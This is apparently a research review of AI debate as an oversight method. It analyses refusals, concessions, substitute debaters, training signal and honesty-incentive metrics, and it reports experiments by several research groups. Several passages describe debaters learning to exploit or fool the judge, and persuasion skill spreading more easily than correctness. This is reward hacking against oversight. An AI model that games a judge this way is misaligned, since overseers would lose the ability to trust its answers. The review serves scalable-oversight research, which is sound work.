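Researchers often exclude refusals from their analyses. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* leaves them out of its main calculations, which makes little difference because the highest refusal rate is 2.4%. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) excludes debate topics on which models consistently refuse to argue for either side, such as abortion and the death penalty, so its results don't show how models behave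 on some of the most contested questions.

*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, shows how much scores can depend on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of its items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%. With refusals excluded, their scores are almost the same, at 44.9% and 44.2%. With refusals counted as failures, those rates imply scores of about 26% and 16%. *GlobeBench* keeps refusals in the count because otherwise each model's score would depend on which items it answered.

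If a model refuses its assigned side, another model can argue that side so the debate still has two. The natural substitute is a "helpful-only" model, one whose developers have not trained it to avoid lying or misleading people. The substitute then gets the practice in defending falsehoods instead of the model that people will eventually use. The NYU researchers considered using a helpful-only model but weren't sure how to get one that was good enough. A commenter suggested suppressing the internal signal that makes Llama 3 refuse, but another replied that the model would still need fine-tuning to debate well.

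The judge may also learn to recognise the substitute. If the substitute appears only after refusals, a judge that recognises its style can infer that its side is 89% likely to be false. The NYU researchers always saw large differences in style or formatting between correct and incorrect debaters, even though both had the same prompts, so a different model would probably stand out even more. One remedy is to replace both debaters whenever either refuses, but the original model would then train on fewer debates.

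If the judge hears about the refusal, the result depends on the form of the verdict. A judge who has to name a winner will rule against the refuser, which is the same as counting the refusal as a loss. A judge who gives a probability might give the refuser 0.11. On an easy question, the false side earns 0.15 by arguing, so refusing lowers its score by only 0.04. On a hard question, refusing lowers the true side's score by 0.44. Training would therefore tend to remove refusals to argue true sides first, which would make the remaining refusals stronger evidence that the refused side is false. The judge should then give refusers even less than 0.11, which again makes refusing little better than losing.

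### When the model refuses the true side

The most likely explanation for the five refusals of true sides in the example is that the model is mistaken about which side is true. Experiments by Kenton and colleagues in 2024 showed that such mistakes are not rare. Both copies of the model share the mistake, so one refuses to defend the truth and the other sincerely defends the falsehood.

A judge who treats the refusal and the speech as separate evidence counts the model's opinion twice. The refusal shows only which answer the model believes, and the judge could have learned that by asking.

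Suppose the model is mistaken on 10 of the 50 hard questions and refuses to argue the true side on 5 of them. If both copies always argued, a judge who is right in 55% of hard debates would get 5.5 of these 10 right on average. If the judge instead rules against any copy that refuses, this falls to 2.75. The judge's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but its accuracy is halved on the questions the model gets wrong, where a supervisor most needs a judge who can disagree with the model.

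Suppose a model refuses to defend the true answer because it thinks that answer is false. Counting the refusal as a loss rewards the false answer in that debate, but over time it also teaches the model to defend sides it doesn't believe, so later judges would at least hear the case for the truth. Dropping the question doesn't reward anyone for the mistake, but the mistake goes undiscovered. Telling the judge about the refusal is the most dangerous choice in this case, because a judge who has learned that refusals are usually right will confidently choose the false answer.

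Only a substitute debater lets the judge hear the case for the truth in the same debate. A helpful-only version of the same model would probably share the mistaken belief but argue the assigned side anyway. A model from another developer might not share that belief, in which case it could argue sincerely.

A designer who lets debaters refuse could require a reason. Claude's remark that a claim was true is too brief to help, but a debater refusing to defend a program's output could identify the line where it thinks the output goes wrong. If the debater is mistaken, its reason may contain the error. The opposing copy has no incentive to point out the error and probably can't see it, so someone else would have to check.

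## How much training signal each option leaves

Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 84 right, the rate Kenton and colleagues measured in 2024 on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Two copies of the model then debate every question.

With assigned sides, all 100 debates are contested, and each has one debater on the false side. Open debate also produces 100 contested debates, but the first copy defends the truth in 84 of them and its opponent has to defend it in the other 16.

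Under free choice, the amount of training signal depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.84 × 0.84 = 71% of questions, both are wrong on 0.16 × 0.16 = 3%, and they disagree on about 27%. If they always give the same answer, they never disagree, and the 16% of questions they get wrong go unchallenged.

Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. For example, the model might always get 70 questions right, always get 2 wrong, and guess on the other 28. It would still average 84, but two copies would disagree on only 14 questions and both be wrong on 9.

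| Protocol | Contested to the end | Right answer unopposed | Wrong answer unopposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Open debate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Free choice, independent errors | 27 | 71 | 3 |
| Free choice, guessing on 28 questions | 14 | 77 | 9 |
| Free choice, copies think alike | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| Assigned sides, but copies think alike and give up any side they disbelieve | 0 | 84 | 16 |
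| Open consultancy | 0 | 84 | 16 |

A proposer-critic debate gives the same numbers as free choice if the critic agrees whenever it would have picked the same answer. In the second-to-last row, refusing at the start instead of conceding after the opening statements makes little difference. Either way, the copy that gives up is on the true side in 16 debates.

### Which rewards reach the choice of answer

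A contested debate produces a verdict, but the model doesn't always learn from it which answer to pick. Many training algorithms only compare rewards for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt whose rewards are all equal. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model on questions with known answers, giving a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and discards every prompt where all the sampled answers get the same reward.

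What the model learns depends on how the outputs being compared differ. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues picked one turn of each debate at random, sampled several versions of it, and continued each version to a verdict. When they picked the first turn, the versions were complete solutions that could have different answers, so the rewards could favour right answers. When they picked the critic's turn, every version attacked the same solution, so the rewards could only improve the attacks. Adding a rebuttal reduces the share of training that affects the choice of answer from about a half to a third, because the answer is already fixed when the rebuttal begins.

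This is one reason debate took longer than single-model training to reach its best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player game stable.

When debaters are assigned sides, the rewards don't train them to choose an answer. The rewards can still improve their arguments enough to help a judge, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

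If the judge sides with the truth in 80% of contested debates, the first copy in open debate earns an average of 0.8 for choosing the right answer and 0.2 for choosing the wrong one, a gap of 0.6. Under free choice, with half a point each for agreeing, the gap is 0.3, as in the prime-counting debate. But both copies choose, so each debate rewards two choices instead of one.

The gap has no effect if the model never varies its answer. For a model that picks the right answer with probability *p*, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

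$$p(1-p)\,g,$$

where *g* is the gap. In open debate, this comes to 0.15 when the model is guessing, 0.08 when it is right 84% of the time, and 0 when it always gives the same wrong answer. An opponent can tell the judge about a persistent error, but the model also has to try the other answer occasionally to discover that it pays more. (An algorithm that compares rewards across questions could still discourage the error, because 0.2 is an unusually low reward.)

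When both debaters give the same answer, a judge who must still name a winner rewards something other than the answer. Kenton and colleagues tested a similar comparison without a debate. They showed the judge two solutions from the same model and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The test was preliminary, and some pairs presumably had different answers, but it suggests that scoring agreement as a draw is safer than forcing a choice.

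### Practice lost to agreement and concession

Under free choice, contested debates become rarer as the model improves. If their errors are independent, two copies disagree on 27 questions out of 100 at 84% accuracy, about 10 at 95%, and 2 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, it takes about 2,500 questions to get 50 contested debates, compared with 50 questions when sides are assigned.

Early concessions mostly reduce practice in the later rounds. If the debater on the false side concedes after the opening statements in 60 of 100 debates, only 40 reach the rebuttals. Those 40 are also unrepresentative, because the debaters who keep going are likely to be those with the most convincing false cases or the most overconfidence.

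Demski acknowledged in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that early resignations in his game would leave less training data for the later rounds, where the system has to learn to defeat dishonest objections. He didn't expect this to slow training much, because if the first debater gives a bad answer, the second again has a reason to object.

Demski's reply shows that the second debater would have a reason to object, but that debater must also notice the error. If the two copies think alike, it has no objection to raise to any of the 16 wrong answers. It must also still be able to explain the error after a long period without practice, and losing that ability starts the cycle Irving and colleagues described in 2018. If the first debater then lies on only one question in 100, the second gets one chance to practise in every 100 debates. Demski's reply is most convincing early in training, when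 bad answers are common and often obvious.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by pairing debaters from slightly different stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the first debater at about 40%, with no clear cycling afterwards. But their critic had a reason to attack every solution, so it was always getting practice, and we can't infer from this result whether a critic that mostly agrees would lose its skill.

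### Does the opponent need training?

Losing practice in training matters less if an existing model can already raise good enough objections when told to. Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs and takes less compute than the training it replaces.

For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and in some experiments 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, this came to about 52,500 outputs and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker judge gave the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then selected in two stages:

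1. For each solution, they favoured the critiques that lowered the judge's score most.
2. They favoured the solutions that kept the highest scores after those critiques, and checked whether the selected solutions were actually correct.

They could adjust the strength of each stage separately. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the best of *n* random draws (with repeats allowed) is the one at rank *k* is

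$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of selection from one draw and 18% from ten.

An invented example shows what each stage can add. Suppose there is one right program and one wrong program, with three critiques of each. The judge scores the right program 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5 depending on the critique, and the wrong one 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1.

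| Program | No critique | Average over the critiques | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the wrong program wins. Adding an ordinary critic makes the right program win, and choosing the most damaging critique widens its lead.

The actual results were similar. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as alternatives, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, and later saw the same general trends on 30 questions chosen more randomly.

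When the researchers selected programs by the judge's score alone, they won more often but were correct less often, so the selection was overfitting to the judge. Adding a critic reduced this overfitting on programming and Lean. On the puzzles, selection without a critic already raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean. Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. The estimates became noisier as selection increased, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

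The averages also hid differences between questions. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input that made the program fail. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. A weak critic tried a tree with two arms of length one and calculated 6, which matched the formula, and the judge ended up 59% confident in the program. A stronger critic said the correct value was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct value is 5, since it takes one step to reach the end of one arm and an average of four more to reach the end of the other. The stronger critic was right that the formula fails, but the selection procedure had no way to penalise its own wrong figure.

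In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers compared two uses for the extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

However, none of these critics could agree with the solution. Their instructions, given in the appendix, were to argue that it was wrong, and on programs and puzzles included the line "You are forbidden from conceding." The study therefore suggests that a critic told to oppose may not need further training, but it provides no evidence on whether a critic that is free to agree would work as well. Even when the critic always attacks, the judge can learn something from how much the attack weakens the case for the solution.

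Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic has to train alongside the first debater. In their preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic gave accuracy similar to, or worse than, training without one. Both results may be right. Selecting among 50 solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, but over a long training run the model can learn a trick that works on question after question. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its method can't detect such tricks. Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A fixed critic probably has similar weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit during training.

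A prompted opponent therefore seems good enough for checking answers or light selection, but long training runs probably need an opponent that keeps learning. The evidence for the second point is limited because Kenton and colleagues report few details of their runs with fixed critics.

### Ways to bring back opposition

One option is to **play out some conceded debates**. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, saved computing time by resigning games that were clearly lost. Its developers turned off resignation in 10% of games and used those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

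With 60 concessions in 100 debates, playing out 10% of them would add 6 full debates to the 40 that already reach the end. This wouldn't change when a debater should concede. If a concession that ends the debate earns a reward of *C* and continuing earns *V* on average, the expected reward for conceding is 0.9*C* + 0.1*V*, which is more than *V* exactly when *C* is. But unlike the result of a Go game, which the rules determine, the result of a debate depends on a judge who can be fooled. If a debater concedes and then wins the rest of the debate, it may have given up too soon, or the judge may have been wrong. Developers would need some questions with known answers to tell which happened.

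The debater also has to keep defending a claim it has abandoned, and rewarding the debater based on the verdict would teach it to do this better. Developers could avoid that by training only on the opponent's speeches in the extra rounds.

When the debaters agree from the start, there is no conceded debate to continue, so the developer has to assign an opponent on some questions. If the copies think alike, assigning one on 20% of the 100 questions gives 20 contested debates. The opponent challenges one of the 16 errors in about 3 of these debates and attacks a right answer in the other 17 or so.

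Assigned objections can also make voluntary ones less credible. If the two copies' errors are independent, the second copy disagrees with the first on 27 questions, and the first is wrong in half of these cases. If the developer also assigns opposition on 20% of the questions where the copies agree, the number of objections rises to about 42, but only 34% of them target a wrong answer. A judge who can't tell which objections are voluntary has to trust all of them less, while one who can tell may ignore the assigned ones, because 96% or 97% of agreed answers are right.

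The developer could also get the second answer from a different model. A commenter on the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggested that critics and judges from the same model family may miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

Even a weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it is right on 70% of questions, independently of the first model. The two would disagree on 36 questions out of 100. The weaker model would challenge 11 of the first model's 16 errors, but would itself be wrong in the other 25 disagreements. In practice, errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking their two conditions for a useful critic in advance, which would show whether a weaker critic is still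 worth using.

Finally, the developer could **give the false side to a model that isn't being trained**. Every question could then have a contested debate without rewarding the trained model for defending a claim it rejects. But nobody knows which side is false on the questions that matter, so the developer can only give the untrained model whichever answer the trained model rejects. On 16 questions out of 100, that answer is true. The trained model would then be defending its own error, and would earn a reward if it won.

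An untrained opponent also stays fixed, so the trained model may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Periodically replacing it with a newly trained opponent would help, but someone would then have to train that opponent to argue for false answers.

### Comparing the options by how much honesty pays

Judge accuracy is a poor way to compare these options, because it depends on which answers the debaters choose to defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much a protocol favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. They run each question twice, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. If the judge gives the defended answer probabilities of $p_T$ and $p_F$ in the two runs, the score is

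$$\log p_T - \log p_F.$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means that honesty brings no advantage.

Under a protocol called OpenTrust, the judge believes whichever answer the model picks. The judge is then 84% accurate in the 100-question example, but both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero.

In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models as the debaters. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to $2(p_T - p_F)$, so halving the score gives the average gap between the two probabilities:

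| Protocol | Score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge's own opinion, no arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty, but its lead over the judge's unaided opinion was small. On easy problems, a judge who is usually right rewards honesty even without hearing arguments. Consultancy did much worse when the judge could ask questions than when the judge read a single argument, possibly because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge.

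The same measure could compare free choice, concession and the other options. In the earlier example, where the judge sides with the truth 80% of the time, the gap is 0.6 in open debate and 0.3 under free choice. It falls to zero if the second debater always adopts the first one's answer, because true and false answers then both earn half a point. Concession also narrows the gap. Suppose a debater with the false answer wins 20% of the time and otherwise concedes for 0.25. It then earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.2, so the gap in open debate falls to 0.4 if the debater with the true answer never concedes.

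The measure can give assigned-side debate and open debate the same score, because the judge may read the same arguments in both, although only open debate lets the model get a higher reward by choosing the true answer. If the model refuses to argue for the false answer, there is no $p_F$ to measure. The score also compares rewards for behaviour that the experimenter prompted, so it can't show whether training would lead a model to the answer with the higher reward.

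An average can also hide questions where the incentive favors the wrong answer. If the gap is +0.8 on the 84 questions the model gets right and −0.45 on the 16 it gets wrong, the average is still 0.6, but training would reinforce all 16 errors. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also look at the worst scores. For free choice and concession, the most informative scores would come from questions where both copies make the same mistake, because neither copy would object to it in normal use.
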